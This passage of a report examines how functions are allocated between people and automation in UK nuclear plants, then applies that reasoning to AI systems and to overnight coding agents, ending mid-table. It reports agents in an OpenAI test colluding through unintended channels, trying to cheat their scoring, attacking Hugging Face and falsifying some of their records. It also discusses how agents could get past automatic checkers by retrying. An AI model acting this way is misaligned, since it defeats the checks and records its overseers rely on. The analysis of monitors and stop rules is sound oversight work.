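Some entries have to be assumptions, because staffing and procedures may not exist yet. ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023), a guide for inspectors, describes the registers that many projects keep of such assumptions and of unresolved issues. If an assumption proves wrong, the dutyholder has to reassess the design and the safety case. For example, the record might include the assumption that a second technician checks the valves after each pump test. If the company later decided to send only one technician, it would have to reopen the record. ONR also warns against leaving project managers to close issues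 alone, since they may overlook the effect on the people doing the task.

### From paper checks to plant monitoring

The team starts with task verification, comparing the displays, controls, alarms, procedures and training that the task requires with those the design provides. For example, an operator who has to confirm that water is reaching every steam generator needs a flow reading for each one. If the design has only a single meter on the common pipe, the allocation fails at this step, before any trials.

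Design verification checks the equipment against codes and standards. It cannot replace the first check, because a legible display may still show the wrong flow.

Validation tests whether people and equipment perform well enough together. It can start with people walking through the task on drawings or in a mock-up, then move to simulators. For a new reactor control room, ONR expects it to end with integrated system validation, in which qualified operators work through normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. By then, the controls, procedures and surroundings should closely match those of the finished plant.

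A simulator run can produce evidence against an allocation, as one did for the UK EPR. After a small leak, with some injection pumps unavailable, operators had to start cooling the reactor by hand within 30 minutes. According to ONR's *Step 4 Human Factors Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011), the companies' analysts concluded from the run that the procedures could not guarantee this. They suggested reordering the procedure, although more automation was another possible remedy.

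EDF and AREVA's own rule for automating protective actions makes the result more striking. It allowed 15 minutes for diagnosis, plus 15 for an action in the control room or 45 for one elsewhere. If the time available was no longer than the total, designers had to automate the action. Read literally, the rule required them to automate any control room action needed within 30 minutes. They may not have meant it to cover a leak combined with failed pumps, but a good record would include the reason for the exception.

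Trials should also cover the whole event with the planned number of staff. If two tasks take 12 minutes each and both must be finished within 20 minutes, each passes when tested alone, but one operator cannot do both in time. The UK EPR's trial of starting its last-resort diesel generators left out the crew's supervisor and safety engineer and did not simulate the side tasks. ONR accepted that the crew could start the generators in time, but the trial was weak evidence about workload in a real event.

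Operator errors are worth testing too. During a simulated steam generator tube rupture, the ONR inspector asked an operator to isolate a healthy steam generator. The automatic diagnosis system kept indicating that the plant was not improving, and the crew eventually corrected the error. The crew were simulator staff who knew which fault was coming, so a surprised crew might have taken longer.

Trials are better at exposing a bad allocation than at proving a reliability claim. If 20 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that crews fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The team therefore also needs to analyse tasks and errors, and to record more than success or failure. Hitachi-GE reported that crews had completed every task in good time, but ONR found that the report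 omitted the time available and the time taken.

Because trials are artificial, ONR also expects dutyholders to monitor the allocation after start-up where appropriate. For the backup water supply, the plant could count false starts and valves found closed after tests. If the safety case assumes one closed valve in 1,000 tests, finding one in the first 200 is weak evidence against that rate, because it would happen by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Finding three would be a good reason to reopen the record, because it would happen by chance only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

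### Signs of a biased allocation

ONR asks inspectors to check for five kinds of bias but does not list the signs of each, so the signs in the table are suggestions.

| Source of bias | Possible sign in a submission |
|---|---|
| Convention in other high-hazard industries | The main reason is that aircraft or oil platforms do it this way, with no comparison of the time available or the consequences of failure |
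| What is technically possible, or comes with a commercial product | The automated functions match the supplier's standard package, and the team dated its criteria after the purchase |
| Lifetime cost | The team rejected a safer option as too expensive without showing that its cost was grossly disproportionate |
| Difficulty of a software safety case | Claims on operators grow after the software misses its reliability target |
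| Belief that people must be able to do what technology cannot | The manual option wins by default, without task analysis or any attempt to change the design |

The fourth sign can be visible in the arithmetic. Suppose a computer is expected to fail once in 10,000 demands and an operator once in ten, for a combined figure of 10⁻⁵. In the next revision, the computer's figure worsens to one in 1,000 but the operator's improves to one in 100, so the total is still 10⁻⁵. Unless the dutyholder has new evidence about the operator, it probably chose the operator's figure to reach the total it needed. ONR advises human factors inspectors to consult their control and instrumentation colleagues when problems justifying software lead to greater claims on people.

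Avoiding a software claim can still be reasonable. Hitachi-GE could not claim high reliability for its computer screens, so it chose to rely on hardwired displays and controls after a fault. This gave the operators better equipment for the same job. ONR pointed out that the screens would still influence operators' understanding of the plant before the fault.

### What ONR found in new reactor designs

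ONR assessed these reactors in its Generic Design Assessment, which reviews a design separately from any application to build it on a particular site. Inspectors sample the evidence and look for serious problems that a developer could not resolve later. A favourable result therefore means that the allocation is good enough to proceed, though better ones may exist.

EDF and AREVA allocated functions for the UK EPR using 13 criteria, operating experience and suggestions from crews. ONR judged the method sound in 2011, though possibly too focused on the time available. The companies supplied no explicit analyses of individual allocations, so the inspector had to work from three task analyses and a simulator demonstration. The allocations appeared largely adequate, but ONR wanted further justification.

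One of those task analyses covered sharing water between the emergency feedwater tanks, which required a worker to open valves in the pump house. The companies assumed that people would fail to share or replenish the water once in 10,000 times. Sequences that included this failure accounted for 3.5 per cent of the calculated frequency of core damage. If people failed ten times as often, that frequency would rise by 9 × 3.5 = 31.5 per cent. ONR thought it might be better to operate the valves from the control room, since a serious event could make the pump house hard to reach.

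ONR raised a formal issue about the wider lack of evidence for human actions. ONR's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) closed the issue after EDF and AREVA had produced a human factors safety case. Most of the riskier operator actions after a fault were still only partly substantiated. In 2011 ONR also raised an issue about the completeness of the AP1000's human factors safety case, and it closed that issue in 2017.

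The UK ABWR is the clearest example of an allocation study changing a design. Early in the assessment, ONR was confident, based on preliminary information, that the allocation was balanced. Hitachi-GE later found too little evidence that anyone had systematically assessed how much the Japanese design depended on human action. It reassessed the allocation by scoring how difficult each task would be for people, using factors such as time, information processing, hostile surroundings and competing tasks.

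The study confirmed the basic allocation but identified 15 more tasks that could be automated. ONR lists nine automatic features that Hitachi-GE added as a result. One injects a neutron absorber if the control rods fail to stop the reaction. Another switches the injection pumps to a different water source, and a third starts the diesel generators in the backup building. Hitachi-GE might have added some of the nine anyway, such as the automatic start of a diverse depressurisation system, because ONR demanded diversity. Even so, the original allocation had seemed balanced at first but could be improved considerably.

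The developers of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor, devised their own method for validating the allocation, which ONR (2022) called best practice. They left the licensee to examine further functions, including those in maintenance. The design met ONR's more demanding risk levels even when analysts assumed that every human error in the risk analysis had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring. This is useful evidence that the allocation would still work if assumptions about human reliability were too optimistic. ONR credits the wider human factors programme with several design improvements, but criticises designers for relying more on compliance with standards than on the needs of the task.

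ONR found the approach to allocation for the Rolls-Royce SMR suitable at the second of three assessment steps, but had not yet received evidence that the company had applied it to security, safeguards and the environment. ONR also found shortfalls in how human factors specialists were represented in option studies and design reviews, which the company promised to correct. Without those specialists, engineers could settle an allocation before anyone has considered the operator. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors* for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, also selected allocation for close examination, along with passive safety and the compact layout.

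The published reports contain more evidence of developers justifying allocations than changing them. The UK EPR followed earlier French reactors closely, and ONR found little sign that its designers had compared human factors options. AREVA NP & EDF gave function allocation a separate section in the human factors chapter in March 2011, when the same design was already under construction in France. Writing down an old decision can still show that it was weak, as it did in the UK ABWR study, but only if the team is willing to change the design.

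### Inherited allocations and older plants

ONR requires the developer of an evolutionary design to check that inherited allocations are still valid, with effort in proportion to the risk, and to show that they keep risk ALARP. For older plants, inspectors look for similar evidence in the periodic safety review, which British sites usually carry out every ten years. Inspectors also check that the dutyholder's method of allocation is still fit for purpose.

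A plant's original designers might have assigned staff to refill the storage tank, expecting the job to take 60 minutes. Thirty years later, an exercise shows that it takes 100 minutes because of new security gates and a smaller shift. Adding the usual 30 minutes for the crew to think brings the total to 130 minutes, far less than the eight hours available. The reviewers can keep the job manual if automating it is not reasonably practicable, but they should correct the record and the procedure.

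The same delays could matter much more to someone who has ten minutes to open a closed valve in the pump room. A motor to open the valve remotely may have been too expensive when the plant opened but may be reasonably practicable now, depending on how much longer the plant will run. The reviewers should not rely heavily on the plant's good record, because its crews will have faced the real event only about six times in thirty years.

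## Giving nuclear plant functions to AI

A review of an old allocation may also find that equipment can now do a job that only people could do when the plant opened. One of the main reasons is machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The 1951 capability list assigned pattern recognition and reasoning from particular cases to people, but learned models can now do some of both. Designers can therefore consider AI for tasks they previously left mostly to the crew, such as diagnosing a leak or planning a cooldown.

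### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers specify conventional automation by stating what it should do for each input, such as starting the pumps when two of four channels read below 25 per cent. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard writes that training data take the place of this specification for a learned model. It adds that engineers probably wouldn't need AI if they could state the right answer for every input.

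Engineers who want a model to locate leaks in the feedwater pipes would have to train it almost entirely on examples from a simulator, because real losses of feedwater are rare and perhaps none at the plant has involved a leak. If the simulator never combines a leak with a faulty flow meter, the model may give a confident but wrong answer when the two occur together in the plant.

Testing is also less informative for a learned model than for a conventional system. A conventional level trip that works at 20 and 24 per cent will almost certainly work at 22. A learned model may be right on two similar inputs and wrong on one between them, so Adelard considers testing alone very unlikely to provide the necessary confidence. Retraining the model to correct one error can introduce others, which means repeating all the tests. A model that kept learning in service would be even harder to justify,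 because the dutyholder would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe.

A model can still outperform the crew on common faults, but its performance on rare ones is hard to quantify. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators concluded in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. Without that figure, designers cannot place the component on Price's graph with confidence or calculate how often it and its backup would fail together.

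### What regulators would accept first

The three regulators distinguish automation, which follows rules set in advance, from autonomy, which allows a system to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A reactor trip is therefore automation, however fast it acts.

The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 has four levels of autonomy. At "insight" and "collaboration", AI assists or augments a person's decision. At "operation", the AI decides while a person supervises, and at "full autonomy" it decides with little or no human intervention. The joint paper forms four regions by combining these levels with the consequences of failure. The examples in the top row of the table are illustrative, and those in the bottom row come from the regulators.

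| | A person decides with help from AI | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: staff search documents with AI | Region 2: AI adjusts the ventilation in a workshop |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: AI helps to design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: AI optimises control or protection |

In region 3 there is time to check the AI's output, so the regulators want a robust process for this. In region 4 a person may be unable to check it in time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the harm when it doesn't.

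ONR wants the industry to move gradually from region 1 towards the centre of this chart. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, proposes starting with uses such as predicting maintenance, drawing operators' attention to particular alarms and answering staff questions. AI with limited control inside hard limits would come next, followed later by full autonomy where a safe state exists. Adelard expects the first low-integrity uses to be accepted within about one to five years, and more critical ones, such as AI in control rooms, within three to ten.

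An AI system's position on the autonomy scale is an imperfect guide to its risk. Adelard rates advice as generally low risk but warns that an advisory system could be dangerous if it misled operators during a critical decision. Adelard also considers whether a failure would be detectable, so an undetectable failure with a minor effect on safety functions gets the same medium rating as a detectable failure with a significant effect.

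ONR's most detailed recent work is *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which describes a seven-month project where regulators and dutyholders examined proposed uses of AI together. They found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR cautions that this is not a formal regulatory position and that acceptance will depend on each detailed design. The report also summarises research that ONR commissioned. The researchers found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but saw more promise in combining AI with other technology.

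ONR is also preparing to assess real applications. ONR (2024) describes a team of safety and security inspectors who focus on AI, and ONR chairs work on an IAEA technical document about AI's safety and security implications. In the draft SAPs, ONR replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", a term that also covers programmable chips. Draft principle SC.3 covers AI used to write a safety case rather than to run the plant. ONR wants the owner of the safety case to check any AI-generated content and to tell readers where AI substantially influenced the analysis.

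The NRC has been asking how far its existing rules apply to AI, which is the subject of its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. It later announced a sixth workshop, with updates on its strategy and its own use of AI. When someone asked whether AI might calculate the effect of control rods and then withdraw them automatically, the NRC neither endorsed nor ruled out the idea, replying that it was preparing for potential future applications.

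### Protection that does not depend on the AI

Engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, and the three regulators warn that AI could needlessly complicate a straightforward system. For example, a comparison with a fixed level is enough to start auxiliary feedwater, and a learned model would make this function harder to justify.

Where AI offers a benefit, the regulators suggest using conventional equipment to limit what it can do. For example, a model might adjust the target water level in a steam generator to make the plant run more efficiently. A simple limiter could reject any target outside 45 to 55 per cent, and the protection system would still start the backup pumps if the level fell to 25 per cent. The model could still swing the target between 45 and 55 per cent every few seconds and wear out the valve, so the limiter should also restrict how fast the target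 changes. The dutyholder can then base its safety claim on the limiter, which engineers can fully specify and test.

Adelard notes that restrictions on AI can become so strict that it loses its advantage over conventional equipment. A model allowed to change the water level by only half a percentage point is safe but probably not worth installing.

Adelard's examples also include an AI trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator. If the AI could start a shutdown but never prevent one, the arrangement would fit ONR's rule that operators may start a safety action but not negate a correct one. The main drawback of this arrangement would be false trips.

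Separate AI systems may not be independent. The regulators point out that AI installed at several reactors could suffer a common-cause failure. If ten plants used the same model to plan maintenance, one gap in its training data could lead all ten to neglect the same component.

### What people would have to do

Reactor operators can memorise the logic of today's protection circuits and recognise when one malfunctions, but they can't do this with an AI model if nobody can trace how it gets from input to output. CNSC, ONR and NRC therefore suggest displays that show the uncertainty in the AI's output, alarms for doubtful performance, and training in taking control and handing it back. They also want dutyholders to consider how to maintain the qualifications of people whose jobs AI assists.

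ONR wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and limits on what each may decide. It is particularly concerned about long-term loss of skill where people make the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable.

These expectations are reasonable but harder to meet than they sound. Task analysis depends on an accurate description of how the equipment behaves and what counts as failure, and Adelard points out that both are often missing for AI. A model may also reach a good result in an unusual way. If it began a cooldown by briefly reducing the feedwater flow, an operator might mistake this for a fault and stop a sound plan.

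### Uses and trials

ONR found in 2026 that operational examples of AI in nuclear installations were still limited, particularly for safety-related functions. The table covers actual and proposed uses.

| Use | What the AI does | Who or what can reject its output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine maintenance | Analyses records and recommends less maintenance | Maintenance staff | Regulators' hypothetical example |
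| Advice in the control room | Analyses the plant's condition and suggests decisions | The operator | Regulators' hypothetical example |
| Searching plant documents | Finds relevant text | The worker who asked | In use at Diablo Canyon in California |
| Inspecting welds | Analyses radiographs and sorts them | A radiographer, for the films that reach one | Under development |
| Measuring waste sludge | Analyses video and advises how full to fill a skip | Qualified staff | No training data yet |
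| Sorting solid waste | Recognises items and selects them | A gamma detector, for the items selected | About 80 per cent detection |

Using AI to monitor the condition of equipment can affect safety indirectly, even though it looks like the safest place to start. In the regulators' example, AI recommends less turbine maintenance, the turbine trips more often, and each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip. If demands on the protection system rose from one a year to three, and the system failed once in 10,000 demands, the frequency of unprotected events would rise from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The dutyholder would need to count trips after introducing the AI as well as check its predictions.

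For an AI adviser in the control room, the regulators expect the organisation running the plant to start from existing standards on control rooms and software, then identify what they do not cover. The organisation could fill the gaps with conventional protection or with techniques that reveal how the AI might fail. This is a way to build a case, but it provides no evidence that the AI's advice improves operators' decisions.

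Document search is easier to check because a worker can compare the result with the original document. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs Diablo Canyon, chose a tool from the company Atomic Canyon to help staff find information in plant records. The risk grows when a language model summarises documents instead of retrieving them, because it can produce plausible but wrong text. For example, a summary of a pump test could read well but leave out the step that reopens the valves. A summary used for safety-related work should link each step to its source, and the worker should follow the approved procedure.

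The weld project comes from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. One AI component looks for defects in radiographs and another classifies them as acceptable or in need of action. The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects, with 95 per cent confidence, which matches the current industry standard. Engineers could demonstrate this by showing that the AI detects 29 defects without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Good manufacturing produces few defects, so even 29 real ones are hard to collect.

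ONR says in one passage that the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones, but in another that the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. Even the first arrangement gives limited protection against missed defects. Suppose 50 films in 10,000 show actionable defects and the AI misses five. A radiographer who samples 5 per cent of the cleared films has only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. A person working alone to the same standard would also miss about five, so the proposal need not make inspection worse. But sampling is better for detecting a decline in the AI's performance than for catching individual misses.

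The developers trained and tested the models on images of each defect type but no images of sound welds, so the results give little indication of how often the system would report defects in sound welds and cause unnecessary rework.

The sludge project, one of two waste applications, uses video of falling drops to estimate how runny the waste is. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If each answer had an 80 per cent chance of being right and errors were independent, about 90 per cent of sets would meet the target. But errors may not be independent, because poor lighting could affect all three drops at once. The AI's role is advisory, and staff decide how far to fill the skip.

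In the sorting project, AI would replace people who pick out particular waste items by eye. The present process combines human inspection with gamma checks and has sent no items to the wrong place. The developers want to keep that record while working faster. At 80 per cent detection, the AI would miss 20 of every 100 items. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector verifies the items the AI has identified, so it would catch a wrong selection but not a missed item. Designers would need to scan the remaining waste too, or keep people looking at it.

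An earlier ONR pilot in 2023 examined a robot working in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, and AI used to support or challenge claims about structural integrity. The three regulators think AI may be acceptable in a glovebox, because the chance of damaging the enclosure may be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' radiation dose. The designer would still have to plan how to recover the robot if it stopped halfway through a task.

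### Small reactors and remote sites

Developers of very small reactors have an economic reason to want more autonomy. Keeping one control room post filled day and night takes about six people. If each costs £100,000 a year, the post adds about £15 to each megawatt-hour from a 5-megawatt plant running 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 8 pence at a 1,000-megawatt plant. Westinghouse, for instance, promotes its eVinci microreactor for remote communities and mines, and describes it as capable of autonomous operation.

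The three regulators note that engineers may be able to achieve autonomy without AI. If a small reactor can shut down and cool itself passively, conventional controls may be enough for steady operation, with a distant crew supervising several sites. AI would be more useful for interpreting unusual readings or planning repairs before anyone could reach the site.

The allocation has to cover the loss of the connection to a remote operator. If AI recommends power changes and the operator can reject them, a failed link removes that check. The reactor should then hold its power or shut down instead of treating the lack of a rejection as approval. Local protection should be able to shut the reactor down whether or not the link is working. An attacker could also use the link to reach the controls, so security specialists need to help decide which commands the plant accepts from outside.

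Giving AI control of a reactor with a known safe state is much easier to justify than giving it full control of one that needs pumped cooling. Workers must still test valves, repair sensors and respond to a fire, so developers should include them when they compare staffing levels.

### When an adviser becomes the decision-maker

Supporters of AI can point to less radiation exposure, faster work and help for small crews. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, argues that nuclear operations are a rigorous testbed for AI assurance because they demand provable reliability. Sceptics reply that people stop checking an adviser that is nearly always right. The regulators share part of this concern and warn that a complacent person is no longer an effective backup. Adelard adds that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they may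 be unable to recognise.

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. In ordinary leaks, a crew working alone isolates the wrong pipe in 5 of 100 cases. An AI adviser is wrong in 2 of 100, and the crew accepts four-fifths of its wrong answers, so the crew with the adviser isolates the wrong pipe in only 1.6 of 100. In unusual leaks, the crew alone is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the adviser in 40. If the crew still accepts four-fifths of the adviser's wrong answers, it isolates the wrong pipe in 32 of 100, more than three times as often as it would alone.

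Designers could reduce this effect by having the crew reach its own diagnosis first, where there is time, or by having the AI withhold its recommendation when readings differ greatly from its training data. Either remedy could fail, because a busy crew may skip its own diagnosis and a model may not detect that a case is unfamiliar. A dutyholder that relies on people to reject bad advice should therefore test them with wrong recommendations in a simulator. If crews reject only two in ten, the safety case should treat the AI as making most of the decisions.

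## Deciding what an AI agent may do without a human in the loop

An AI agent is designed to make decisions itself, unlike an adviser, which makes most of the decisions in practice only when crews seldom reject its advice. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as the ability to run programs, search the web or send messages, and it keeps choosing and taking steps until it finishes a task or something stops it. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through the public service of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The four steps that ONR uses for a control room can also show which parts of an agent's work need a person.

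### Eight functions and who should perform them

Suppose a nuclear company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its maintenance-planning software overnight. The agent has internet access, works for ten hours and takes an action every five seconds, or 7,200 in all. Most actions stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can change only a copy of the software.

To estimate how many go further, the table below uses a ratio from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which 720 of 10,000 actions cross the sandbox boundary. The table's other entries are judgements about this invented case.

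| Function | Time available | Times a night | Reversible? | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next step | Seconds | 7,200 | Yes, until the agent acts | Wide use, but few published failure rates |
| Run code in the sandbox | Seconds | About 6,700 | Yes, by discarding the copy | Engineers can test the sandbox's limits |
| Contact outside systems | Seconds to minutes | Up to 500 | Often not | Automatic checkers miss some harmful requests |
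| Detect out-of-scope action | Before the action takes effect | 7,200 | A miss may do permanent harm | Checkers did far better than people in one large test |
| Stop the agent | Seconds | Once or twice | Usually, at the cost of lost work | A simple cut-off is easy to test |
| Resume after a stop | Hours | Once or twice | Not if the agent then does harm | Very little |
| Widen permissions | Hours to days | Less than once | The permission is, but its effects may not be | Poor, because many users grant too much |
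| Investigate an incident | Days to months | Rarely | Yes, others can correct the findings | Poor for AI alone, and people cannot read everything |

Speed, frequency and reliability also decided which safety functions in a nuclear plant had to be automatic. Reversibility matters more for an AI agent than in a plant because people can undo most of what an agent does. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. The figure is approximate because Claude made the classifications. In a sample of nearly a million, it is still about 8,000 actions.

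| Function | Allocation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next step | A person approves the plan, and the agent chooses the steps | One plan settles a great deal, while each step settles little |
| Run code in the sandbox | Agent | The work is fast, frequent and reversible |
| Contact outside systems | Automatic for listed addresses; a person approves anything irreversible | Nobody can recall a message after sending it |
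| Detect out-of-scope action | Automatic, by a checker separate from the agent | Every action needs the same attention |
| Stop the agent | Automatic and separate, though people and the agent may also trigger it | Delay can be costly and a false stop is usually cheap |
| Resume after a stop | People | There is time to find out why it stopped |
| Widen permissions | People other than the one waiting for the work | The change affects every later action |
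| Investigate an incident | People, using AI to search the records | The conclusions need judgement, but the records are too long to read |

Users of coding agents already divide planning from execution in roughly this way. In an economic study, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. They also read plans critically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of that coding agent reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action.

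The checker should be separate from the agent because training pushes the agent towards finishing its task. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the agent may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas a second AI system can be used only to decide whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. For a similar reason, British designers prevent less important systems from sending signals to reactor protection.

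### Stop automatically, restart by hand

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) notes that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. The overnight agent would take another 120 actions in that time, so stopping it has to be automatic. The equipment that stops it should be simple and out of the agent's reach. For example, a program on another computer could cut the network connection and freeze the sandbox.

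People should also be able to stop the agent, and the agent should be able to stop itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it might not stop at the right moments. A reactor operator may start a safety action but not negate a correct one, and the agent should likewise be allowed to stop itself but never to cancel a stop.

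Stopping the agent every time the checker refuses an action would be impractical. In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a checker reviewing the 518 actions that leave the sandbox in a night would wrongly block at least one on about 87 per cent of nights. Anthropic instead returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, and stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

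This rule gives a persistent agent several attempts. The same checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that tried a harmful action in three different ways would succeed 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83³). Designers should therefore set a lower limit for actions that could do more harm. An attempt to alter the agent's own permissions or records could stop the run at once, while a blocked download would not have to.

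With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The upper end is about the failure rate that ONR would accept for a computer-based safety system without a robust justification. A checker of this quality needs a different kind of backup, such as a network that lets the agent reach only a fixed list of addresses.

Suppose the company makes 1,000 runs a year and the agent attempts something seriously harmful in one run in 100. The checker would miss 1.7 of these ten attempts a year. If the network list independently stopped 99 per cent of those, one attempt would succeed about every 59 years. The list would not stop harm done through a permitted address, so it should be short.

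A person should decide whether to restart a stopped agent, because the same signal can have very different causes. Three refused requests in a row might mean that a supplier has changed its web address, or that the agent has followed instructions an attacker hid in a web page. A count of refusals can't distinguish the two. In the first case someone can correct the list of allowed addresses and restart the agent, and in the second they should discard the night's work. An unattended agent can usually wait until morning, so it should stay stopped even if the trigger clears, just as a reactor's safety system does not reset itself.

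People should also decide when to widen an agent's permissions, but the evidence on how well they do this is discouraging. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule to approve some commands automatically. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The person waiting for the work has a reason to grant broad permissions, so someone else should approve a lasting change, as with a veto on a plant's protection system. Temporary permission is safer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a system in which users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for one session.

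### Why approving every action fails

Most incidents with agents are mundane. Anthropic's internal log records one agent that deleted shared work after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change a live database. An incident in July 2026 was much larger. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They looked for ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information about the scoring.

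METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Reviewing each message or file for 30 seconds would have taken:

70,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 583 hours

That is almost 15 forty-hour weeks for one person. The exchange lasted about five days, so keeping up would have taken five people on duty around the clock, which requires about 30 staff working in shifts.

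A large company could afford 30 reviewers, but 30 seconds is rarely enough to judge a message that depends on dozens of others. Approval prompts would not have caught the exchange either, because they cover only the kinds of action that designers planned for, and these messages travelled by a route that OpenAI had not intended for communication.

The next table shows the overnight agent's workload. Its rates come from OpenAI's example and Anthropic's sample, so they are only a rough guide to another company's agent.

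| What a person reviews | Actions a night | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 7,200 | 60 hours |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 518 | 4 hours 19 minutes |
| Irreversible actions | 58 | 29 minutes |
| Actions on which the automatic checker stops and asks | 2 | 1 minute |

Reviewing every action would take six people all night for each agent. ONR tells inspectors to scrutinise any allocation that has people process large quantities of data, quickly or over long periods, or that demands high repeatability, and reviewing every action does both. Spending half an hour reviewing the irreversible actions is more reasonable, provided that something identifies them correctly before the agent takes them.

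Users approve nearly all the requests they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 per cent in its account of how it built the checker, and 97 per cent in August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. The rate matters less than whether people refuse the right requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 per cent, and *Auto-review*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, reports that its checker blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it examines.

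Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when they approve an AI agent's actions, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic checker blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

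The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little. The checker allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers and the checker had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent, hardly more than the checker alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no stake in the software they were working on. People may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the decline over a session is what Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict.

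Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently than new users do. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which is sensible but requires someone at the screen.

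The investigators also struggled with the volume of records. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many extremely long. METR says it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. Designers should therefore store records where the agent cannot change them, and investigators should check an AI system's findings against the originals.

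The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedy would work, an inquiry that could take weeks or months. A narrower first inquiry could establish which models and safeguards were involved and help people decide whether an agent should restart before the full inquiry ends, perhaps with fewer permissions.

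### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system "in a safe state". Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

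Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border work.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before many of them were due to begin. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts that delay at 16 months and the delay for Annex I products at 12 months, which moves the date for those products to 2 August 2028. An agent that only corrects planning software may fall outside both annexes.

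In the meantime, most of the rules in use are the ones developers build into their products. The table compares Article 14 with the automatic approval modes that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026.

| Question | Article 14 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
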